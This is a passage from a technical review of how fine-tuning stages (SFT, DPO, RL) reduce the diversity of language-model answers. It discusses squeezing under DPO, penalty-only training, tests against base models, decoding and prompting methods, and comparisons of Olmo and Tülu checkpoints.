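| Penalize apple | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 1.49 |
| Reward apple | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 1.11 |

Penalizing plum and rewarding apple both increase apple's lead and result in nearly the same entropy. But the odds of mango against fig, which start at 3.75, rise to about 4.7 when training penalizes plum and fall to about 3.0 when it rewards apple. Neither step acts on mango or fig directly, so a drop in fig's probability relative to mango's doesn't show that training penalized fig.

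Ren and Sutherland prove two parts of the squeezing effect for a simple classifier: the penalized answer always loses probability, and the most likely of the other answers always gains it. Squeezing also tends to be stronger when the distribution is already concentrated on few answers and when the penalized answer is already unlikely. Language models are more complicated because all their answers depend on shared parameters, so a training step aimed at one answer also changes the probabilities of similar answers. The effect also applies at every token rather than once per answer.

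### Measurements from DPO

DPO penalizes the rejected reply in every pair, so it is a natural place to look for squeezing. In standard DPO, people or other models wrote both replies in advance, and the model being trained may assign both a low probability. Ren and Sutherland tracked the probabilities of the preferred reply, the rejected reply and various similar replies during DPO. None rose, not even that of the preferred reply, which DPO is meant to encourage. The probabilities fell further when the model had first gone through a longer SFT stage, which fits with squeezing being stronger when the distribution is more concentrated.

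If all the tracked replies become less likely, the lost probability must have gone to other replies. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured where it went in Pythia-410M, a small open model that they trained on Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences. The log probability of rejected replies fell by 26.35 and that of preferred replies by 11.90, while that of the model's own most likely output rose by 5.85. A fall of 11.90 divides a reply's probability by about 150,000, although for a 100-token reply this is a drop of only about 11% per token.

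Replies unrelated to either member of the pair fell by 27.55, slightly more than the rejected replies. DPO's own measure of success doesn't show these drops because it depends on the margin, which is how far the preferred reply has pulled ahead of the rejected one. The margin grew by 14.45.

Mouiche and Bahi then compared DPO with several alternatives, including IPO, which uses a different loss, and their own method, Gate-DPO, which lowers a rejected reply's probability less strongly once that reply has become unlikely. All changes below are in log probability.

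| Training method | Margin | Preferred replies | Unrelated replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO after extended SFT | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

The last three methods have similar margins, but the loss among unrelated replies ranges from 1.42 to 20.27. A single summary score hides this redistribution of probability, as entropy does for the fruit answers. The success of Gate-DPO fits the proposed mechanism but doesn't isolate it, because weakening the push against unlikely replies also slows the growth of the margin in the training loss, which keeps the push toward preferred replies strong for longer. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) describes how squeezing appears in models that process both images and text when the model already gives the rejected reply a very low probability.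 It attributes the squeezing to the unregulated push against such replies, not to preference training as such.

These measurements are strong evidence for squeezing, but weaker evidence that squeezing explains the narrow answers of commercial assistants. Pythia-410M is very small by current standards, and Mouiche and Bahi trained for five or six passes over the data. Users also might not miss an unrelated reply, since it isn't necessarily a good answer. A more direct test would measure the relative odds of several valid answers to one prompt before and after DPO.

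### Penalties that preserve diversity

Penalties do not always squeeze a model's outputs into a narrow range. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on penalties alone stayed fairly diverse. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight attempts per problem in each round. One version of the training only rewarded correct attempts, and another only penalized wrong ones.

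Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on rewards alone quickly reduced its entropy, while training on penalties alone kept its entropy close to the starting model's throughout. PPO and GRPO, two standard RL algorithms that use both signals, produced entropy between the two. The same pattern appeared in pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Training on rewards improved single-attempt results, but the model did worse than the starting model when given more than eight attempts. Training on penalties improved single-attempt results almost as much, and the model still matched or beat the starting model at 256 attempts.

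Pass@k measures diversity only indirectly, since a model can solve a problem once in 256 attempts even if it can produce only one solution. But the pass@k and entropy results together are convincing evidence that rewards caused most of the narrowing in these experiments.

The method of Zhu and colleagues differs from DPO mainly in which replies it penalizes. It penalized attempts the model had just sampled, so the penalties fell mostly on answers to which the model gave high probability. This resembles penalizing apple in the fruit example, which raised the entropy. An answer with a probability of 0.02 would be sampled, and so could be penalized, only about once in fifty samples, whereas DPO's fixed pairs can penalize it on every pass over the data.

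The loss in their analysis also differs, because it contains each sampled token's probability instead of the logarithm. This multiplies the size of each update by that probability. A penalty on plum, at 0.02, is then a fiftieth as strong, and the step that previously raised apple from 0.60 to 0.69 would raise it only to 0.602. The probability taken from a wrong answer still goes mostly to the most likely alternatives, as in squeezing. But when the wrong answer was itself the most likely, this makes the next most likely answers more probable.

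This result may not carry over to open-ended requests. In mathematics, a penalty means that an attempt was wrong. If a scorer accepted every real tree as an answer to "Name a tree", there would be almost nothing to penalize, and training on penalties alone would barely change the probabilities of "oak" and "maple". In preference data, however, a good reply can be rejected simply because the rater liked the other one more.

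Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPS* that squeezing also limits GRPO, which samples from the model itself and scores each attempt against the average of a group of attempts at the same problem. In their account, penalties work as intended while the distribution is balanced. Once a few replies dominate, the wrong attempts still sampled are often unlikely ones, and penalizing them shifts probability to the dominant replies instead of to other correct solutions. As evidence, they report that pass@128 on a competition test didn't improve steadily as training continued. This evidence is indirect, because a model could also stop improving for other reasons, such as running out of new problems it can solve.

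Huo and colleagues also tested a remedy that alternates GRPO with training the model to imitate some of its own earlier attempts, favoring those to which it assigned low probability. On one of five contest benchmarks, this raised pass@128 for a smaller Qwen model by 10 percentage points over GRPO, to 63%. The improvement shows that spreading probability over unlikely attempts can help, but doing so would probably help whether rewards or penalties had caused the concentration.

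The two explanations are compatible. Rewards could concentrate the distribution early in training, as Zhu and colleagues observed, and penalties could then squeeze it further. Their experiment wouldn't reveal that second step, because a model trained only on penalties stays varied and may never become concentrated enough for squeezing to begin. Testing for it would require taking a model that rewards have already narrowed, training it further with penalties alone, and measuring whether the odds among the remaining correct answers become more lopsided or more even.

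## Testing a finished model for hidden alternatives

Retraining a model to find out what happened to the answers it now rarely gives is expensive, and few people outside its developer can do it. Cheaper tests work on the finished model. An experimenter can compare its probabilities with those of the base model, change the sampling method, or change the prompt. Another useful test is to prompt the base model like an assistant and measure how much its range of answers narrows.

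### Comparing probabilities with the base model

The most informative of these tests requires both models' probabilities. The experimenter lists candidate answers, finds the probability each model gives each one, and divides it by that model's total for the list, so that each model's probabilities add up to one. Here is an invented example with four fruits.

| | Apple | Mango | Fig | Plum | Total |
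|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, raw | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Fine-tuned model, raw | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Base model, renormalized | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned model, renormalized | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 1 |

The division, or renormalization, matters because a base model often does something other than answer. In the example, the base model names one of these fruits only 20% of the time and otherwise continues with, say, another quiz question. Mango's raw probability rises from 0.04 to 0.06 after fine-tuning only because the fine-tuned model almost always answers, while its share of the fruit answers falls from 20% to 6%.

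The ranks show that apple was already the favorite and that plum dropped from second place to last. The odds of mango over fig stayed at 2:1, so fine-tuning favored neither over the other. The odds of apple over mango rose about sevenfold, from 2:1 to almost 15:1, and the odds of plum over mango fell ninefold, from 3:2 to 1:6. Relative to mango and fig, fine-tuning promoted apple and suppressed plum. A diversity score for the fine-tuned model would be the same even if plum had never been popular.

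Parikh ran this kind of comparison on open models whose base versions are public. For each of the 96 categories in the census, the candidates were the top answers from the pool of 105 models, usually about six. The base models already ranked the pool's favorite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. In OLMo 3.1 32B, SFT left this figure at 68% but raised the favorite's share of the candidates' probability from 0.44 to 0.58.

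This is good evidence that many favorites were inherited and that SFT then strengthened them, at least in this model. On a single prompt, going from 0.44 to 0.58 would multiply the favorite's odds by about 1.8. The change looks much larger in sampled replies, where the pool's favorite went from 23% of the model's answers to 54%. Part of that jump comes from the model learning to answer at all, which a comparison over a fixed list of candidates does not measure.

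The 68% could have stayed unchanged even if the favorite gained first place in some categories and lost it in as many others. The choice of candidates is a bigger limitation, because they all came from the answers of finished models, nearly all of them fine-tuned. If fine-tuning had removed "plum" from every assistant's answers, plum wouldn't be on the list, and the comparison would miss the drop in its probability. A list meant to detect suppressed answers should also include the base model's common answers.

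Experimenters can also compare the two models token by token along a whole reply. Wang, Yang and colleagues cite earlier findings that base and fine-tuned models mostly agree on the next token, and that their disagreements are often about style, such as formatting marks and function words. But two models can agree on the most likely token and still give it very different probabilities. If the base model gives "apple" a probability of 0.5 and the fine-tuned model gives it 0.99, they agree, but fine-tuning has multiplied the odds of "apple" by 99. A difference in function words can also change the content of a reply, since "Try an" can be followed by "apple" but not by "mango".

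### What can distort the comparison

Base and fine-tuned models work best with different kinds of input. Parikh gave the base models a plain question-and-answer text and the fine-tuned models a chat message, so some of the rise from 0.44 to 0.58 may come from the format. Giving both models the same plain text may put the fine-tuned model at a disadvantage. When Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026) did this with Qwen 2.5 in *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*, the fine-tuned version translated and summarized worse than its base model, probably because it wasn't getting its usual chat format. One check is to score the fine-tuned model in both formats. If the odds differ as much between formats as between the two models, the comparison is weak evidence about training.

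Each answer can also be spelled in several ways, and fine-tuning can change which spelling the model uses. Suppose the base model splits apple's 0.08 probability evenly between "Apple" and "apple", while the fine-tuned model always capitalizes. Scoring only "Apple" would halve the base model's figure and make apple's rise look twice as large, unless the other fruits were split in the same way. Adding the probabilities of all the spellings solves this for single words, but longer replies still have to be sampled and grouped by meaning.

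The worst errors come from measuring a probability at a point where the model wouldn't give its answer. Researchers often scored multiple-choice questions by taking the option letter with the highest probability as the first token of the reply. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared these first-token choices with what six chat models actually wrote. On 414 survey questions about public issues, the first-token choice differed from the written answer in 66% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13% for the largest. Many replies were refusals, and others could open with a phrase such as "Sure" instead of an option letter.

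Small details of the prompt changed the first-token scores a surprising amount. When the instructions included a sample question with the reply "Answer: C", C had the highest score about 85% of the time for the largest Llama 2 model, although its written answers were spread more evenly. These models are old, and the problem was smaller in larger ones, but it can affect any model that writes something else before its answer.

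A quick safeguard is to add up the candidates' probabilities before renormalizing. The fine-tuned model's total in the fruit example is 0.98, so its odds describe nearly all of its replies. A total of 0.001 would mean the odds describe replies the model almost never gives. Testing models that write out their reasoning takes more work, because the probability of an answer depends on the reasoning before it. The experimenter has to sample the reasoning many times and average the answer's probability over those samples.

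Researchers can't run this test on most commercial assistants, because developers rarely publish the base model and many services don't return full probabilities. Parikh can therefore apply the findings about training in open models to the leading commercial ones only by analogy.

### Changing the decoding

An experimenter who has only the fine-tuned model can still change how it picks tokens. Raising the temperature makes rare answers more common, so plum may turn up in a hundred draws where it was missing before. That would show that plum still has some probability after fine-tuning. It wouldn't show whether plum used to be more likely, because temperature only rescales the model's current probabilities, and different training could have produced the same ones. Temperature also doesn't change which tokens are more likely than others, so it can't restore plum to second place.

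Blocking the first choice works in a similar way. Suppose a model answers apple with probability 0.80, mango with 0.12 and fig with 0.08. If the decoder sets apple's probability to zero and rescales the rest, mango gets 0.60 and fig 0.40. The odds of mango over fig are still 1.5, but measuring them takes far fewer samples, because a hundred draws now contain about 60 mangoes and 40 figs instead of 12 and 8. The experimenter can then compare these odds with the base model's. Blocking is harder in full sentences, because a model that can't write "apple" may still name a variety such as Granny Smith.

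Telling the model not to give its first choice is a different test, because the instruction changes the prompt and so may change the odds among the other answers. When Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of calls. If the instruction only removed 42, which made up 78% of the original answers, 37 should have made up about 11% of them. Comparing that figure with 37's actual share of the original answers would show whether the instruction did more than remove 42.

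High temperatures also raise the probability of tokens that make no sense. In the next invented example, apple has a probability of 0.90, nine other fruits have 0.01 each, and the remaining 0.01 is spread evenly over 50,000 unsuitable tokens.

| Temperature | Apple | Nine other fruits | Unsuitable tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1.3 | 60% | 17% | 23% |
| 1.5 | 30% | 14% | 56% |
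| 2 | 4% | 4% | 92% |

As the temperature rises, the other fruits become more likely at first, but above about 1.3 they lose probability to the unsuitable tokens. Each of those tokens is extremely unlikely, but there are so many that together they soon account for most of the probability.

In *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) analyzed this effect with two measures. Precision is the share of a model's output that is plausible, judged against a reference such as human text, and recall is the share of the reference that the model's output covers. Entropy rises with temperature even if the output turns into nonsense, but recall rises only if the new outputs belong in the reference. For a simplified model of text, they proved that recall eventually falls as the temperature rises, under conditions that seem realistic. The main condition is that only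 a small part of the vocabulary fits at each point in a text. On programming problems, they estimated that less than 0.1% of the vocabulary accounted for 90% of a strong model's probability.

Verine and colleagues' experiments mostly agreed with the theory. In a small arithmetic task, recall rose and then dropped to zero as temperature increased. On programming problems and stories, it improved little or not at all before it fell. For the programming problems, they defined recall as the extra share of problems a model solved with 100 attempts instead of one. They conclude that a model needs training for coverage before temperature can make it usefully more varied.

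*Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) reports that a temperature of about 1.9 gave an OLMo model's text roughly the same entropy as its training data. However, less of the generated text was plausible, and a separate language model assigned it a lower probability than the training data. Sampling from a fine-tuned model at a high temperature can likewise match the base model's entropy without recovering the base model's answers.

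Moderate changes to decoding settings usually affect how often a model gives its most common answer, but not which answer is most common. Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on general instructions and 30 example metaphors, then asked it for metaphors on five topics that the examples didn't cover, using several decoding settings. On average, the most common metaphor made up 39% of the replies at their usual settings, 28% at temperature 1.2 and 48% with a stricter top-p. The same metaphor remained the most common in 14 of 15 comparisons with the usual settings.

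Other methods also use the base model during decoding. Wang, Yang and colleagues switch between the two models from word to word, for instance by using the base model wherever it gives no next word a high probability. They report a joint improvement of 21.3% in diversity and quality over the best competing methods. Sumita and colleagues build a single model from the lower layers of the fine-tuned model and the upper layers of the base model. The output of almost every such mixture varied more in meaning than that of the fine-tuned model alone. Both methods are promising ways to get varied text, but they are ambiguous as tests, because an alternative in the output may come from the base model and not from anything that survived fine-tuning.

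### Asking for other answers

Changing the prompt needs no special access, so it works on commercial models too. The simplest change is to ask for a less common answer. In the earlier version of the census, 44 models gave only four different answers when asked to name a fruit. When Parikh asked for an unusual fruit, there were twelve. The answers were still very concentrated, with durian at 44%, rambutan at 34%, and the top three fruits together at 84%.

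Asking for unusual answers can also miss ordinary alternatives. In the survey of American undergraduates, 14% named orange first when asked for a fruit, but orange made up only 3 of the 828 fruit answers in the full census. All these models surely know the word, but orange is neither the most typical fruit nor an unusual one, so neither prompt is likely to produce it. Its rarity doesn't prove that fine-tuning suppressed it, because the base models may have named it less often than the students did.

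Asking for a list avoids this problem, since a model that lists ten fruits has to go beyond apple. *Verbalized Sampling* also asks for a probability with each answer, as in "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities." The experimenter requests only a few answers at a time, because quality dropped when lists got too long, and repeats the request until there are enough. Asking for answers below a given probability pushes the model toward rarer ones.

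*Verbalized Sampling* attributes the method's effect to a difference in the most likely reply to each kind of prompt. The most likely reply to "Tell me a joke about coffee" is one particular joke, which a model with low diversity will tell repeatedly. If the prompt asks for several jokes with their probabilities, the most likely reply is a whole set of jokes, which according to the paper approximates the variety that the base model learned in pretraining. In creative writing, the method raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 compared with asking directly, and recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. More capable models tended to gain more.

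The 66.8% is the share of the base model's diversity score that was recovered, not the share of its answers that came back. If a base model often named plums and pears, and its fine-tuned version listed durians and rambutans, the score could recover completely without either original answer returning. An experimenter would have to compare the two models' answers to find out whether the original ones had returned.

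The stated probabilities may not match how often the model gives each answer. In one of the paper's examples, a model asked for a US state lists Alaska with a probability of 0.17, but it wouldn't necessarily answer "Alaska" 17% of the time if asked for a single state. Jang and colleagues found that a model can describe a distribution without being able to sample from it.

The probabilities may not be necessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares *Verbalized Sampling* with a plain request to list all possible answers, measuring what share of the possible answers to simple questions each list covered. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% with the plain request and 77.6% with the original *Verbalized Sampling* prompt. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. Much of GPT-4o's gap seems to come from where the instruction appeared. When the plain request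 was in the system message, which sets general instructions before a conversation begins, coverage dropped to 76.3%. Asking for a list therefore seems to account for most of the coverage, at least on simple questions, and a plain request is an easier way to start looking for hidden answers.

### Removing the reasoning or the chat format

Fine-tuned models often answer in a fixed format, and the format might restrict their answers. The Think models in the Olmo 3 family write out their reasoning before answering. Karouzos and colleagues started each reply with an empty reasoning section so that the models had to answer directly. They then repeated their diversity measurements on 15 tasks, using the model versions from after SFT, DPO and RL.

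Diversity barely changed. The embedding-based diversity score for stories rose by 0.046, while the gap between the base model and Think was 0.34. On an instruction-following test, diversity rose by 0.025, against a gap of 0.153. Accuracy fell much more, by 18% on school mathematics and 32% on geometry.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss of diversity is in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and that users can't restore the diversity by switching off the reasoning. The experiment supports this well for Olmo 3. The evidence is weaker for their broader claim that nothing done at inference, when the model is in use, can solve the problem alone. Removing the reasoning is only one change to the prompt, and they acknowledge that it is an unfamiliar one for models that have learned to reason first. Asking for a list might still produce other answers from the same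 weights, as it did with the models in *Verbalized Sampling*.

The census also gives a reason not to generalize from Olmo 3. Of the 25 models that let users turn reasoning off, 22 gave more unusual answers without it. Developers had designed these models to answer with or without reasoning, so answering directly was normal for them. The scores are not quite comparable, however, because Parikh measured how unusual the answers were, not how much they varied.

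Chat templates, which wrap each request in markers that show who is speaking, may also restrict the answers. According to Fortier and colleagues, Yun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Format* that structured templates reduce diversity. An experimenter can test this by sending a fine-tuned model the same request with and without the template. Any valid answers that appear only without the template must have survived fine-tuning. The experimenter also needs to check the answers' quality, because fine-tuned models can perform badly without the template, as Qwen 2.5 probably did.

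### Prompting a base model like an assistant

The tests so far check for variety in a fine-tuned model, but researchers can also check for narrowness in a base model. If a base model gives the same few answers as an assistant model once the text around the request sounds like an assistant, then fine-tuning didn't have to create the preference for those answers.

Fortier and colleagues tried this with three base models and the five topics from their metaphor experiments. The models completed a basic prompt, such as "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", and an assistant prompt that added "Sure! Happy to help." to the beginning. They drew 100 completions for each topic. With the basic prompt, the metaphors for time were varied and included a rubber band and a worm. The table shows the most common metaphor for each topic with the assistant prompt.

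| Base model | Time | Nostalgia | Doubt | Language | Hope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | river, 87% | time machine, 30% | shadow, 51% | bridge, 21% | light, 33% |
| Olmo 3 7B | thief, 85% | blanket, 31% | shadow, 30% | bridge, 56% | candle, 29% |
| Qwen3 8B | thief, 76% | ghost, 16% | shadow, 37% | bridge, 43% | lighthouse, 34% |

A few friendly words were enough to make base models give one metaphor for time in most of their replies. This is strong evidence that such a narrow distribution can exist before fine-tuning. The evidence is weaker for the other topics, where the most common metaphor usually stayed below 50%. The basic prompt also produced messier text, which made the metaphor harder to extract automatically, so some of the difference between the prompts may be measurement error.

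The test is less successful at predicting which answer will dominate after fine-tuning. The Olmo base model compared time to a thief in 85% of completions, but the sample replies Fortier and colleagues print from its fine-tuned versions all compare time to a river. If those samples are typical, fine-tuning made river much more likely relative to thief. Fortier and colleagues suggest that a base model may contain several potentially dominant answers, and that different prompts or training examples bring out different ones.

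Their tests with example metaphors support this idea. They showed a base model three example metaphors before requesting one about time. When the examples were familiar comparisons, to a rollercoaster, a drug and a storm, 82% of the model's metaphors compared time to a river and 17% to a thief. Only 27% used a river after less conventional examples, which featured a library, a garden and a kettle, and 71% were spread over 26 metaphors other than river and thief. Examples about nature led to more images from nature, such as mist and fog.

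A base model's answer distribution therefore depends on how it is prompted, so no single distribution represents the model before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may seem to have changed little if the experimenter prompts the base model with familiar examples, but the same fine-tuning could look drastic if the examples are less conventional. Trying several base prompts and reporting the range is safer.

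Yang and Holtzman's experiment with opening words offers similar evidence. When they started a base model's reply with a typical assistant opening such as "Sure", its branching factor fell, as it does in fine-tuned models. This supports their view that the narrow paths already existed in the base model, though a lower branching factor doesn't necessarily mean fewer answers. The opening also has to be short, because one like "Time is a river that" would narrow any model's metaphors by supplying the metaphor itself.

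Another difficulty is that the pretraining text of recent base models may include conversations with earlier assistants. Qwen3 needed less prompting than the other two models to settle on a metaphor, and Fortier and colleagues suggest that its pretraining data may have contained more of these conversations. If so, an assistant-like prompt might make a base model imitate other fine-tuned models. Its most frequent metaphor would then predate its own fine-tuning but might result from the fine-tuning of those other models.

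### What a recovered answer proves

Asking a fine-tuned model for several answers can show which alternatives it can still give, but not whether training suppressed them. Suppose two fine-tuned models always answer "apple" when asked for a fruit, and both include "plum" when asked for ten. Model A's base version answered "plum" half the time, and model B's almost never did. Training suppressed "plum" only in model A, but the two lists look the same.

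The prompt also affects how much a recovery shows. Nearly any model will include plum in a list of fifty fruits, and a request for a purple fruit with a stone strongly hints at plum. A recovery is more informative when the prompt is short, doesn't hint at the answer, and produces it often. Failure to recover an answer is weak evidence that the model has lost it, because another prompt might still work.

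An experimenter can learn more by both changing the prompt and comparing probabilities. They measure the odds of plum against mango in the base model and the fine-tuned model, using the same two prompts for each. Here are two possible results for fine-tuned versions of the same base model.

| | "Name a fruit" | "Name a fruit other than apple" |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3:2 | 3:2 |
| Fine-tuned version C | 1:6 | 3:2 |
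| Fine-tuned version D | 1:6 | 1:6 |

Both versions suppressed plum when asked for any fruit. The effect carries over to the other request in version D but disappears in version C, so fine-tuning seems to have lowered plum's odds in version C only for one kind of prompt. Identifying the training stage or examples responsible requires earlier checkpoints or new training runs.

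## Following the change through training

In 2022 a writer using the name janus published *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post about an OpenAI model called text-davinci-002. The model gave almost the same reply every time to questions with many reasonable answers, and janus blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI later reported that it hadn't used reinforcement learning on this model, only supervised fine-tuning on replies written by people and on model replies that raters had given the top score. In a follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), Arthur Conmy and Beren Millidge compared base models with fine-tuned ones and found no consistent gap in entropy.

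The mistake was easy to make because imitating highly rated replies can narrow a model much as RL does. Suppose a model recommends apples and mangoes equally often, and raters give the top score to 40% of its apple replies but only 20% of its mango replies. The top-rated replies then include two apple replies for every mango reply, and a model that imitates them closely will recommend apples twice as often as mangoes. RL could have produced the same 2:1 odds. To tell which kind of training changed a model, researchers need checkpoints from before and after each stage.

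Kirk and colleagues made one of the first controlled comparisons of this kind and found that replies varied less after RLHF than after SFT alone. O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, traced the loss of diversity on creative tasks to the reward step. But Peeperkorn and colleagues saw the steepest drop at DPO when models wrote stories, and Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, attributed less varied solutions to reasoning problems to SFT. These researchers used different models, training data and tasks, any of which could explain why they identified different stages.

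### Three lines from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues removed one of these differences by comparing 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, all descended from the same base model. Its developers had fine-tuned that model along three lines:

- Think went through SFT on worked solutions by two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, followed by DPO and RL.
- Instruct went through the same three stages with different data. Its 2.2 million SFT examples contain no written-out reasoning and come from more sources, among them GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.
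- RL-Zero is a group of six models that skipped SFT and DPO and went straight from the base model to RL.

For each of 15 tasks, Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 replies to each of several hundred prompts, removed any reasoning, and scored the final answers. The table gives the average change in embedding-based diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's score.

| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Left at the end |
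|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The 38% loss for Instruct combines two rounds of SFT, because Instruct SFT started from the Think model after Think SFT, not from the base model. The first round cut diversity to 38% of the base model's level, and the second raised it to 62%. On the XSum news summaries, for example, the score went from 0.45 in the base model to 0.09 after Think SFT, 0.28 after Instruct SFT and 0.08 after Instruct DPO.

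SFT can also make a narrow model more varied. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the recovery to the wider range of sources in the Instruct data, but note that it also reflects the effect of retraining a model that has already narrowed. Some of the recovered variety probably had little value. A GPT-4.1-mini judge preferred the news summaries to human-written references 96% of the time after Think SFT, 52% after Instruct SFT and 94% after Instruct DPO. DPO may have removed many poor summaries when it reduced diversity.

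The loss at each stage also varied by task, which the averages don't show. On the five tasks involving stories, contested questions and general requests, Instruct lost an average of 55% of the base model's diversity by the end of SFT and only another 8% at DPO. On the other ten, which involve summaries, programming and reasoning questions, it lost 29% by the end of SFT and another 31% at DPO. A researcher who tested only stories would attribute the loss to SFT for both Think and Instruct, while one who tested only news summaries would attribute it to SFT for Think and DPO for Instruct.

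Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO removed little diversity from Think because Think had little left. Results on tasks where both lines entered DPO with similar diversity support this. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Think scored 0.109 and Instruct 0.112 before DPO, which then removed 7% and 4% of the base model's diversity, respectively. On WildBench, a set of real user requests, it removed 2% in each line. However, the developers changed the data (including the preference pairs), the starting model and the form of the replies together. The comparison therefore shows that the same sequence of methods can narrow a model at different points, but it doesn't isolate the reason.

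The 93% for RL-Zero is weak evidence that RL is harmless, because most of these models had barely changed in any respect. They solved between 50% and 61% of the school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, and the judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. One exception is a version trained longer on programming, whose success rate on HumanEval rose from 1.6% to 66.5% while its diversity score rose slightly, from 0.41 to 0.44. The diversity score covers both correct and wrong programs, so it doesn't show whether the correct ones stayed varied.

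The sampling settings don't explain these results. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the developers recommend 1.0 for the base model. The lower temperature reduced the base model's score by about 11% on average, so the true loss during SFT is, if anything, larger than the table shows.

### One-word answers at each checkpoint

Embeddings respond to style, and SFT changes style a great deal. One-word answers avoid this problem. Parikh ran each of the 96 census prompts 20 times on the published checkpoints of OLMo 3.1 32B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B (a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1). The table shows how often each checkpoint gave the most common answer in the 105-model pool, and the average entropy of its answers.

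| | Base | SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool's favorite, OLMo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| Pool's favorite, OLMo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Pool's favorite, Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |
| Entropy in bits, OLMo 3.1 32B | 3.19 | 1.35 | 1.15 | 1.09 |
| Entropy in bits, OLMo 3 7B | 3.04 | 1.87 | 1.49 | 1.43 |
| Entropy in bits, Tülu 3 8B | 3.92 | 2.93 | 2.88 | 3.00 |

SFT produces the largest change in all three models by both measures. In the 32B model, the effective number of answers falls from about nine to two and a half at SFT, and only to about two after that. In OLMo 3 7B, DPO accounts for nearly a quarter of the total fall in entropy. In Tülu, DPO and RL slightly reduce its agreement with other models.

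Two errors affect the measured fall in entropy at the SFT step, in opposite directions. Entropy estimated from 20 answers can't exceed 4.32 bits, and Tülu's base model is already close to that limit, so its real fall may be larger than measured. But Parikh sampled the base models as raw text completions, so part of the fall is just the model learning to answer. The comparison over a fixed list of candidates in the previous section avoids this second error and shows a much smaller change.

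### Why studies blame different stages

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, reached the opposite conclusion, that diversity is lost during preference training. Liu's main measure is the single-cluster rate, the share of questions for which all of a model's sampled replies, usually ten, fall into one group. In the main comparison of stages, the rate was 0.0% for the base model, 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO.

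The single-cluster rate responds mainly to the last part of the narrowing. If a model's most likely answer has a probability of 0.2, the chance that ten replies all give it is practically zero. That chance is still only 3% at a probability of 0.7, but it rises to 11% at 0.8 and 35% at 0.9. Suppose SFT raises the answer's probability from 0.2 to 0.7 and DPO raises it to 0.8. The single-cluster rate would rise from 0% to 3% after SFT and to 11% after DPO. DPO would look like the main cause of the narrowing, even though SFT multiplied the answer's odds by more than nine and DPO by less than two.

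Liu's grouping method has a similar effect. The main version compares the two-word sequences in the replies, so it can put two replies with the same meaning into different groups. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, one fully fine-tuned model had a single-cluster rate of 40% with this version and 79% when Liu grouped the replies by embeddings. A model could therefore settle on one answer during SFT but keep varying its wording, and the main version would show low diversity only after DPO made the wording more uniform.

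The measure probably isn't the whole explanation, though. Liu also reports that the average entropy per token fell from 1.175 to 1.055 nats at SFT and to 0.776 at DPO. By that measure, too, DPO had more than twice the effect of SFT. Token entropy includes variation in wording, but it has no threshold that would hide an early change. DPO may have narrowed this model more because its developers used different data from Olmo's. Liu's replication on Tülu 3 supports an effect of the training recipe, since the single-cluster rate was only 0.5% after DPO and RL.

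The length of the replies also matters. Fortier and colleagues measured how similar in meaning the replies to their 100 open-ended prompts were after each training stage, and the table shows their results.

| Average similarity | SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Tülu 8B | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Tülu 70B | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

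DPO made the Tülu models' long replies noticeably more alike, but Parikh found almost no change at that stage in the smaller Tülu model's one-word answers. The prompts differ, but a simple explanation is that DPO changed which answer Tülu gives less than it changed how Tülu develops and phrases a reply, which one-word answers can't show.

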